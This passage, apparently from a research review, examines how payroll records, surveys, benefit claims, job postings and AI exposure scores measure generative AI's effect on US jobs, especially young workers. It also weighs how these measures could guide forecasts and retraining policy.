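Unemployment claims also vary too much to reveal a modest effect. According to California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), the three-month average of claims from highly exposed jobs fell by about 700 in October, to 49,800, which is within the normal range of variation. If 58% of laid-off workers file, 700 claims correspond to about 1,200 layoffs. AI could therefore put that many exposed Californians out of work every month without the total looking unusual. The direction of change can also depend on seasonal adjustment. In September, adjusted claims rose slightly, while the unadjusted average fell by 4.4%.

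### Disagreements that come from the question

Unemployment claims leave out most of what the payroll study measures, which may explain why the statewide result for California seems to contradict it. When a firm stops hiring graduates, claims don't rise because nobody is laid off. Young people who do lose jobs often haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, and the tracker leaves 16- to 25-year-olds off its chart because its data include too few of them.

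The sources conflict more sharply on layoffs. Hyman and colleagues conclude that firms have been dismissing exposed graduates as well as hiring fewer of them. In the payroll records, young workers in exposed jobs became no more likely to leave their employers. Both findings could be true, even for the same workers, because departures include resignations as well as dismissals. Suppose that out of 100 workers, 10 used to resign each year and 2 were dismissed. If 6 now resign and 4 are dismissed, departures have fallen from 12 to 10 while dismissals have doubled. The two sources also cover different age groups.

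Studies of the CPS differ from the payroll study partly for the same reason. Brookings describes a 2025 paper by Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, which found that unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI under most of the exposure measures they tried. Kaymak's later work at the Cleveland Fed found that unemployment rose more in such occupations. Neither result tests the payroll finding, because employment and unemployment don't always move in opposite directions.

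The unemployment rate for recent graduates has risen more over two years than the rate for young people without degrees. In EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* (2026), Ozimek and Goldschlag call the exclusive focus on unemployment rates the biggest weakness of the case against AI, because those rates omit anyone who isn't looking for work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the report for its comparison with the CPS.

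The CPS and payroll results are more similar when researchers use both sources to study the same question. Atkinson and Yamco at the Dallas Fed used the CPS to study the payroll study's question and, like that study, linked AI exposure to falling employment only among young people.

However, the CPS sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in each monthly sample. Chance alone would typically move a count of 35 by about 17%, and the estimates for individual occupations often jumped by 20% or more from one month to the next.

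Research from Denmark seems to contradict the American findings most directly. A 2025 paper by Humlum and Vestergaard combined surveys about chatbot use with administrative records. Hyman and colleagues summarise it as showing that firms adopting AI didn't significantly change their employment patterns. Frank and colleagues report that in a second wave of the research, nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them, but with no measurable effect on earnings. The pay differences between users and non-users predated ChatGPT.

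This is strong evidence against large effects on people who have jobs and use chatbots, because it measures actual use instead of inferring it from an exposure score. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because someone a firm never hired has no chatbot use to report and no earnings there to compare. The firm-level result does bear on hiring, and it conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's American study, in which junior employment at adopters fell by 9%. But adopters in that study are firms that advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work, which is a much bigger step than encouraging staff to use a chatbot.

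The Swedish results are compatible with the Danish ones for similar reasons. Lodefalk and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in relative terms, which could happen even if the average chatbot user's pay stayed the same.

### Disagreements that come from the data

In at least one case, researchers studied nearly the same question with two datasets and got opposite answers. Lambert and Schindler found in career profiles that remote work, not AI, explained most of the fall in the junior share of new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar regression on payroll records. The figures below give the change in the junior share, in percentage points, for one standard deviation of each exposure. The payroll figures compare 2025 with 2019.

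| | AI alone | AI, with remote work included |
|---|---|---|
| Career profiles, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Payroll records, by state and occupation | −1.06 | −1.52 |

Once the regression includes remote work, most of the AI estimate disappears in the profiles, but in the payroll records the AI estimate grows by almost half and the remote-work estimate shrinks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the results differ because the samples differ. That isn't certain, because they changed both the records and the definition of a junior hire at the same time, basing the definition on age instead of the job's seniority.

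The payroll estimate also depends on its starting year. With AI alone, the figure for 2018 was −0.43 relative to 2019, almost the same as the −0.48 for 2022. Starting from 2018 instead of 2019 would reduce the fall by 2025 from 1.06 points to 0.63. Because choosing between two ordinary pre-pandemic years changes the estimate by 40%, its exact size deserves little weight.

### The sources side by side

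The table covers the American sources. "Effect on the estimate" means the likely effect of the main error on a study's estimate of jobs lost in exposed occupations.

| Source | What it counts | Delay | Age and occupation detail | Main error | Effect on the estimate | Latest finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP sample | Full-time staff at ADP's clients | One to two months | Both, in detail | Mostly large firms that survived; missing job titles | Too large for the whole country | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind the rest in June 2026 |
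| ACS | People in work | About a year | Both | Changed weights in 2024 | Too small | Gap of −0.022 for 2022 to 2024, or −0.047 unweighted |
| CPS | People in work, searching or neither | A few weeks | Both, but very few people in each group | Small samples and falling response | Too uncertain to show a moderate loss | Unemployment among recent graduates up over recent years, but no significant jump in summer 2026; longer searches in exposed occupations |
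| Linked wage records | Employees, hires and departures | Four to six months | Age and industry, no occupation | Industry stands in for occupation | Either direction | Young employment down 12% in the most exposed industries |
| Federal benefit claims | People drawing benefits | Weekly totals, with detail later | 22 occupational groups | Omits people who can't or don't claim | Too small for beginners | Risk rose from early 2022, then levelled off |
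| California claims | New applications for benefits | Two to four weeks | Both, but few young people | The same omission; nobody checks the occupations | Too small for beginners | No statewide rise; higher among graduates and in the Bay Area |
| Job postings | Online adverts | Up to two weeks | Occupation, no age | Adverts that lead to no hire | Too small if AI adds office adverts; too large if measured from the 2022 peak | Fall began before ChatGPT; partial recovery since 2025 |
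| Career profiles | Job histories that people post | Months or years for new workers | Both, partly estimated | Late and missing profiles | Too large for recent junior hiring | Junior employment 9% lower at firms that adopted AI |

Most of these errors matter because they changed after 2022, and by different amounts in jobs more and less exposed to AI. The new ACS weights affected less exposed jobs more, and employers' use of AI to write job adverts has probably grown fastest in office work.

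Many of the errors are also worst in the newest data. Payroll workers without a job title may get one later, people fill in their profiles over several years, and California revises its counts as late claims arrive. Any effect of AI should be largest in the newest months, since more firms use it than ever. A sudden change at the end of a series therefore deserves more suspicion than the same change two years back, even though a real effect of AI would look the same.

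No single dataset avoids all of these measurement errors. Beech notes that the linked wage records would be far more useful if they included workers' occupations, and that a growing number of states ask employers for job titles, hours or locations. Even with that information, the records would leave out independent contractors.

### Whether the errors are independent

When several studies agree, their agreement is worth most if each could have gone wrong in its own way. If *k* studies have errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ (rho), then their average is only as precise as the average of

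k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent studies. Five studies with unrelated errors count as five. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. At 0.8 they count as 1.2, and adding more studies of the same kind barely helps.

Nobody has measured this correlation for research on AI and jobs, but it can't be close to zero. The payroll study, Frank and colleagues' work on claims, one of the two measures in the California tracker, and Iscenko and Curto Millet's work on postings all take their exposure scores from GPT-4's 2023 ratings, so they share any mistakes in how those ratings rank occupations. Random errors in the ratings would make all four understate the effect of AI. If the ratings mainly pick out desk work, all four would attribute desk work's troubles to AI.

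Several studies also share a data supplier. Revelio supplied the profiles for Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of employers, Lambert and Schindler's study of remote work, and Frank and colleagues' analysis of graduates. Lightcast supplied the job adverts for the New York Fed, for Iscenko and Curto Millet, and for Ahn and Carollo. The New York Fed's study and Iscenko and Curto Millet's both date the fall in postings to before ChatGPT, using different exposure scores but largely the same adverts.

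Benefit claims are a more independent check on that timing, because a mistake in removing duplicate job adverts can't affect how many people apply for benefits. Claims data also show exposed occupations doing worse from early 2022. Together with the pre-trends in the payroll records, this makes it very unlikely that the early start is an artifact of one dataset.

The fall in employment of young workers also has fairly independent support. The ADP sample, the linked wage records and the CPS reach people and record their jobs in different ways, and all three show the fall. They agree much less on its size.

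Agreement between sources makes it more likely that the gap between exposed and less exposed workers is real, but it provides almost no evidence that AI caused it. All the American sources cover the same economy, with the same pandemic, interest rate rises and slowdown in office hiring. If one of those caused the gap, every source would still show it, even if its data were perfectly accurate.

Evidence that doesn't rely on exposure scores is therefore especially useful. Hosseini and Lichtinger identify adopters from US job adverts, while Humlum and Vestergaard survey Danish workers about their AI use and link the answers to official records. The two studies use different data and disagree about whether adoption changes employment. Repeating the Danish design in the United States would show whether they disagree because they cover different countries or because they define adopters differently,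 but it would need American records that link each firm's use of AI to the people it hires.

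## Which measures can support forecasts and policy

Until the United States has such records, governments have to rely on existing measures, whether to monitor the labour market, decide whom to help, or predict what will happen to jobs. The same measure can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another. A measure used to decide who gets retraining money has to be more accurate than one that only prompts someone to check whether hiring has slowed in an occupation.

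Five tests help to sort the measures:

- Stable sign: a reasonable change of method, such as a different start date, shouldn't turn a loss into a gain.
- Small revisions: last year's figure should look much the same when researchers download the data again.
- Known coverage: researchers should know who is missing.
- Timeliness: the figure should arrive while there is still time to act on it.
- Closeness to the outcome: the measure should count jobs, hires or people looking for work, and not something that might lead to them.

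Even a measure that passes all five can't show whether AI caused the change.

| Measure | Sign | Revisions | Coverage | Delay | Closeness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Estimates can flip with the rater or the chatbot's users | Large, with each new model or release | Nearly all occupations for ratings, one company's users for chat records | Short | Far from job loss | Choosing what to study |
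| Job postings | Depends on the start date | Frequent | Unknown share of ads with no job behind them | Up to two weeks | One step before a hire | Early notice of broad trends |
| Hiring of young workers | Down in exposed jobs in several sources | Large for the size, small for the direction | Known but uneven | One to six months | Close, for beginners | Monitoring; choosing an age group to help |
| Time taken to find a job | Longer in exposed jobs and in others | Small | Leaves out the occupations of people who have never worked | A few weeks | Close, for people searching | Monitoring; planning help for the unemployed |
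| Total unemployment | Doesn't depend on exposure scores | Small | Whole population, with falling response | A few weeks | Close, but mixes all causes | Judging the state of the whole labour market |

### Five measures tested

Exposure scores do worst on stability and closeness. Researchers can at least test stability by repeating an analysis with different scores. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) did this with five exposure measures from four papers, and also looked at several outcomes besides employment. It found little sign that AI had affected unemployment or the number of people leaving the labour force. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor likewise recommends that governments publish a range of estimates and never base training or education plans on one model's score. Equitable Growth goes further and calls the scores "conjecture" rather than measurements.

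These scores can still help in choosing which occupations to study. BLS used scores by Felten and co-authors, and later the 2023 ratings, to decide which occupations its staff should research for its employment projections. If a score is wrong there, an analyst wastes some time on an occupation that AI hardly affects, or looks too late at one that it does affect, but the error doesn't keep anyone out of a training course.

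But using the scores this way complicates Anthropic's check of its own score against BLS's projections. If BLS looked hardest for AI's effects in occupations with high scores, and lowered some projections as a result, the scores themselves could explain part of the slight link that Anthropic found. This effect was probably small, because the 2023 ratings alone showed no link.

Data on job postings are available quickly, but anyone can pick a start date that gives the answer they want, as the figures for software developers show. A government that monitors postings should therefore choose a baseline in advance, preferably one before the pandemic.

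Of the five measures, the hiring of young workers is the most useful for judging whether AI is making first jobs harder to get. Payroll records, government wage records and the CPS all agree on the direction of the change, though the ACS shows a much smaller gap than the payroll records do. The usual hiring rate divides hires by employment, so it can recover just because employment has shrunk. Officials can avoid this by dividing hires by the number of people in the age group. If a state has 100,000 people aged 22 to 24 and employers hire 8,000 of them a quarter instead of 10,000, this measure falls from 10% to 8% and stays there until hiring picks up.

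The time people take to find a job measures harm to workers more directly than job postings do, and governments can act on it without knowing whether AI is the cause. Someone who has searched for seven months needs income and help finding work whether the cause is AI or high interest rates. Search time is weaker evidence about AI's effect, since searches have also lengthened in occupations less exposed to AI.

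Total unemployment passes four of the tests easily but is too imprecise to show an effect of the size that researchers are debating. Crane and Soto estimated that there would have been about 500,000 more coding jobs without the slowdown since ChatGPT's release. If each of those missing jobs had added one unemployed person, the national rate would be about 0.3 percentage points higher (500,000 out of a labor force of 171 million). BLS designs its survey to detect a monthly change of about that size. The actual rise would be too small to detect, because it would be spread over three years and many of those people would be working elsewhere. A low unemployment rate is therefore good evidence against mass job loss, but it shows almost nothing about how AI affects beginners.

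### Occupations once listed as at risk

To support forecasts, a measure also needs a record of correct predictions. Exposure scores resemble earlier lists of jobs at risk of automation from the 2010s. The best-known estimate, by Frey and Osborne, was that 47% of US jobs were at risk.

In a 2022 BLS review, *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, Michael Handel examined occupations that widely cited writings had named as vulnerable to robots and AI. He compared their growth in 1999–2009 with their growth in 2008–2018 and with BLS's projections for 2019–2029. If the new technology had reduced employment in these occupations, they should have shrunk faster or grown more slowly in the second period. He found little support for a general acceleration of job losses or a break with earlier trends.

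According to Handel, the lists went wrong because their writers tended to consider the jobs a machine could take but not the extra demand that cheaper goods and a growing population create. They also read too much into occupational titles. Some estimates counted three million truck drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but that category includes drivers who also sell what they deliver. Only 1.7 million people drove heavy trucks, and some of them drove cement mixers and had no long motorway routes.

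The review is a good test of the old lists but a weaker guide to generative AI, because it came out four months before ChatGPT and covers earlier kinds of AI. Part of it also compares forecasts with BLS projections, which are themselves forecasts and mostly assume that technology will progress at its past rate. A sharp break in them would therefore be surprising. The review's observed figures, which run up to 2018, are stronger evidence.

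The old rankings may still have contained some information. In slides for the Chicago Fed, Broady matched 73 of the 80 occupations that a study of Copilot use had singled out to Frey and Osborne's risk scores. Between 2019 and 2024, average employment fell in the high-risk and moderate-risk groups and rose in the low-risk group. Occupations within each group varied widely, so a ranking like this could be right about averages and still be a poor basis for advising one person about one job. The pandemic also occurred during this period, and older technologies were still reducing employment in some of the same occupations.

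The newer scores have done worse so far. The economist Gad Levanon compared the Felten index and the 2023 ratings with employment changes in BLS's survey of employers, whose 2025 figures came out in May 2026. One had a correlation of +0.28 with job growth and the other +0.05. Clerical and sales jobs fell sharply, while much professional and managerial work, which both scores rate as highly exposed, grew faster.

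Levanon concludes that the scores are broken as measures of who will lose work soon. That seems right for forecasting, because forecasters need scores that correlate with job losses, and these don't. But AI could still have affected jobs. If professional jobs grew by 8% with AI but would have grown by 12% without it, the scores would still correlate positively with growth.

Frank and co-authors' combination of measures tracked unemployment risk better, but they fitted it to past outcomes. Testing it as a forecast would require setting the ranking first and checking it against outcomes some years later.

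### The official exposure categories

BLS has now published a ranking that researchers could test in this way. On 27 August 2026 it released four categories of AI exposure alongside its *Employment Projections* (2026), which cover 2025 to 2035. According to the trade publication TechInformed, BLS combined five outside sources to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Three estimate what AI could do by comparing its abilities with the abilities or tasks each occupation requires. The other two use records of what people do with Claude and Copilot.

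The top category has 206 occupations, about a quarter of the roughly 800 in the projections. That number doesn't measure how many jobs are in danger, because the categories only compare occupations with one another. If more capable AI doubled every occupation's exposure, each occupation would stay in the same category.

Using five sources protects the ranking against an odd result in any one of them. It protects less against errors that several sources share, such as a tendency to rate all desk work highly. The two usage sources also make the ranking depend partly on who uses those two products.

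AI-exposure measures are meant to help researchers and employment agencies see where work may change. In an early example, California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, plans to combine its own employment data with such measures to monitor changes (*EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*).

BLS warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that exposure doesn't imply job loss, and its own projections for occupations in the top category support this. The categories don't separate work that AI takes over from work that it helps with, and BLS says not to read them as forecasts of employment, wages, productivity, the spread of AI or the replacement of workers.

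| Occupation or group | Projected change in employment, 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| Customer service representatives (very high exposure) | −5% |
| Web developers (very high exposure) | almost +4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | +7% |
| All occupations | +3.5% |

Horrigan and Vasilauskas report similar results using their own ranking of occupations by AI exposure. Employment is projected to grow in all four quartiles of the ranking, and the outlook for the most exposed occupations depends on how much education they require, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026), published three weeks before the new categories.

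BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that staff start from historical trends and depart from them conservatively, where there is "convincing evidence for a change". The projections therefore aren't predictions about AI either. BLS defends this approach by noting that past technologies took time to change how businesses worked. The method will do well if AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did, but its projections will lag behind events if AI spreads faster. BLS calls the uncertainty very high and redoes the projections every year.

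Some of the steepest projected falls in employment also have little to do with chatbots. BLS projects 26% fewer switchboard operators, mainly because of automated phone systems. It projects the same percentage fall for data entry keyers, which it attributes to a mix of AI, scanning software and mobile devices. Counting all these losses as caused by generative AI would overstate its effect.

### A ten-billion-dollar mistake

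Yin and Ogut use a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund to show what a wrong ranking could cost. When they distribute the money according to a ranking built from chatbot records, 39% of it, or $3.9 billion, goes to occupations that no longer count as exposed once they reweight the ranking to match the workforce.

They also find that occupations that appear in the records tend to have higher pay and more educated workers. A fund guided by the records would therefore tend to favour people who are already better off. It could miss workers whose occupations hardly appear because they have little access to AI or because software has already replaced them.

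The 39% measures how far two rankings disagree. It would equal the share of money wasted only if the workforce-weighted ranking were correct, and that ranking also has serious faults, such as putting cashiers near the top. If the correct ranking lay somewhere between the two, using the first would waste less than $3.9 billion, but using the second would waste money too.

A perfect ranking of occupations by exposure could waste more money. Suppose the fund gives $1 billion to each of the ten most exposed occupations, and AI reduces employment in four of them and raises it in six. Then $6 billion goes to the six where AI raises employment. Some people in those occupations might still benefit from training, but they aren't the people the fund was set up to help.

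A programme can avoid ranking occupations by basing eligibility on what has happened to a person. It could help anyone who has searched for work for six months, including graduates who have never had a job. It would reach some people whose unemployment has nothing to do with AI, and it would come too late for anyone who wanted to retrain before losing a job. But it wouldn't send money to web developers with secure jobs just because a model rated their tasks as exposed.

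### What workers report

Asking people whether they have lost a job because of AI is more direct than using exposure scores, but it may overstate the losses. In a 2026 YouGov survey, about 3% of workers said they had lost a job this way. Applied to the US labour force, that is about 5 million people, roughly three-quarters of the number unemployed in November 2026. This is possible, because most of them could have found other work since, but job losses on that scale should have been easier to find in the other data.

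Surveys tend to exaggerate rare events because far more people can wrongly answer yes than can wrongly answer no. If AI had taken the jobs of 0.5% of workers, and 2.5% of everyone else blamed it by mistake or ticked the wrong box, the survey would show about 3% of workers losing their jobs to AI, and five out of six of those reports would be false.

People who have lost their jobs often can't know why. An employer may blame AI for layoffs it had already decided on, or blame the economy after buying software that does the work. Graduates who were never hired have no job loss to report, although the best-supported effect of AI is a fall in the number of first jobs.

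Workers' expectations are much gloomier than their reports. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. The average worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. In a separate 2024 survey, Americans put their chance of losing a job for any reason within one year at 13%, which compounds to about 24% over two years. If both answers were right, AI would soon account for most job losses.

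Among people who don't use AI at work, the mean was 18%, but 53% thought the chance was below 5%, so the rest must have averaged about 35%. The mean was higher among people who use AI, at 25%, and it rose by 3.2 points with every ten extra hours of use a week. People who used AI for programming or designing technology tended to be more afraid than people who used it for writing.

To look for the job losses, the researchers then grouped occupations, used the 2023 ratings to predict the share of workers in each group who use AI, and compared groups before and after ChatGPT's release. For every additional ten percentage points of predicted use, job postings fell by 2.7% and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

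The margins of error rule out a collapse but not substantial harm. Postings could have fallen by up to about 8%. The share of workers becoming unemployed each month, normally around 1.1%, could have risen by up to 0.37 points, or a third. When Hartley and colleagues replaced the 2023 ratings with Anthropic's score, they estimated a statistically significant 11% fall in postings. They distrust that result because firms that were already cutting costs may have pushed staff to use AI, which would make AI use a result of the firms' difficulties. The change in the estimate again shows how much the findings depend on the score used.

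Their paper describes workers' fears as not borne out by the data. That is true of the period it covers, but the unemployment data end in November 2025, and most of the answers about the next two years concern later months. The test also covers workers of all ages in broad occupational groups, where a fall in the hiring of beginners would hardly show. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are forecasting correctly or misreading their own experience. For now, the fears are useful for predicting behavior. Workers who expect to lose their jobs tend to spend less, so even unjustified fears can affect the economy.

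### What employers report

Employers know better than their workers why they cut jobs, but they have reasons not to be frank. Hartley and colleagues name seven big companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, that have given AI as one reason for mass layoffs since 2025.

Investors may reward a company that says it is replacing staff with software and punish one that admits it hired too many people. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* says that many companies blamed AI for layoffs meant to correct pandemic over-hiring or impress investors. It points to earnings calls and financial filings, often from the same quarter in which executives had cited AI to journalists. TechEquity is an advocacy group that wants to challenge the idea that AI's effect on jobs is inevitable, so it has a motive to favour this account. Over-hiring and automation can also both contribute to the same layoff, since a firm that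 already wanted to cut staff may do so once it thinks software can cover the work.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about cutting jobs because of AI. TechEquity cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. A company may prefer to talk about restructuring if it sells to the public or needs its remaining staff to cooperate in introducing the software. The least visible way to cut jobs is to stop replacing people who leave, which involves no layoffs or announcement.

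Whether employers attribute layoffs to AI therefore depends partly on their audience. In 2025 New York State began asking employers, on the form they file before a mass layoff, whether automation had contributed. In the first few months no employer said that it had. Announcements to investors probably overstate the role of AI, and official forms probably understate it, so neither count is a reliable measure of the number of jobs lost to AI. Changes in these counts are also hard to interpret, because the counts would rise if employers became more willing to blame AI, even if AI were not causing more layoffs.

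### Proposals for better data

Adding workers' occupations to government wage records would be the most valuable improvement, because the records already cover most employees and show who was hired and when. A growing number of states ask employers for job titles, according to an August 2026 article from Equitable Growth. Job titles alone are not enough, because the programs that convert them into occupation codes often assign the wrong code. Small employers would have to do extra paperwork, and records that combine a person's employer, job and pay would need strong protection.

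Records of who works where would still need to be linked to records of which firms use AI. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have pointed out that combining business surveys with worker data lets researchers study how technology changes the structure of the economy. They also see a place for private sources such as ADP and LinkedIn. But private companies can stop sharing data or change what they collect. Before sharing its records with researchers, ADP also removes employers' identities, which are needed for linking.

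Surveys could add questions on AI. According to Yin and Ogut, the Census Bureau already asks about it in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, and Bick and co-authors do so in their own survey. Unlike chatbot records, such surveys cover people who don't use AI, so they can measure the share of workers who do. Bick and co-authors find that this share is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks.

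A survey of workers can be too small to give reliable estimates for each occupation. A sample of 8,000 workers spread over 800 occupations would average ten per occupation, with far fewer in the small ones. Adding the survey's questions to the Current Population Survey (CPS) would give a larger sample, but the longer interview could discourage households from taking part, and they already respond less often than they used to.

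Layoff reporting has attracted the most political interest. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department about layoffs related to AI. New York's experience suggests that many firms would report none. A rule would also need to define which layoffs count. If a firm lets 100 people go, buys an AI system that does a third of their work and gives the rest to colleagues, it could defend reporting 0, 33 or 100. Firms would have less room for choice if they had to report facts that an auditor can check, such as which occupations shrank and which software they bought that year. Layoff reports would still miss firms that shrink by not hiring.

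*Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 major studies for O\*NET, the Labor Department's task database, and makes recommendations for an official index of AI's effect on each occupation. It finds that most of the research relies heavily on O\*NET's own data. An official index would save researchers from choosing among competing scores, but they would all inherit its mistakes unless the Department also published the separate ratings behind it.

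### Acting early or waiting

The case for acting early is that better data will take years, while the people who may need help are looking for work now. The American Community Survey arrives about a year late, and occupational data may not settle whether a new kind of job loss is happening until long after the first affected graduates have given up on their field. TechEquity sorted 28 widely cited studies and found that 13 predict or report significant displacement, 13 are unclear and 2 expect new jobs to make up for the losses. This disagreement doesn't mean the risk is zero, and TechEquity argues that society doesn't have to wait for a consensus before acting.

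The case for waiting is that acting on a mistaken estimate can also do harm. Yin warns that a worker who reads that their occupation is highly exposed may reasonably conclude that the job is in danger. A student who avoided data science for that reason would miss out on an occupation that BLS expects to grow by 35% in ten years. Handel also recalls that fears of automation in the 1950s and 1960s led to congressional hearings, a series of BLS studies and a presidential commission, then receded when growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5%. That history is more reassuring about total employment than about particular occupations, and AI may spread faster than earlier automation did.

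How strong the evidence needs to be depends on a policy's cost and on whether its benefits depend on AI being the cause. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $4 billion of harm if AI is behind the fall in young people's hiring, but none otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance that AI is responsible is above 25%. If it would also prevent $1 billion of harm when the cause is something else, it would at least cover its cost either way, and researchers wouldn't need to identify the cause first. The benefits of better statistics and help with job searches depend less on the cause than those of retraining for a list of occupations or a tax on automation.

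Governments could also decide in advance what would make them act. A state might agree to expand help for new entrants if both payroll and wage records show hiring of people under 25 falling by more than a tenth over a year. Requiring both sources guards against an error in one. If each gave a false alarm in one year out of ten, and their errors were unrelated, both would do so in only one year out of a hundred. Waiting for both would delay action, because wage records take four to six months to arrive. A recession would also trigger the expansion, which would be a fault in a programme meant only for people harmed by AI, but not in one for anybody who can't find a first job.
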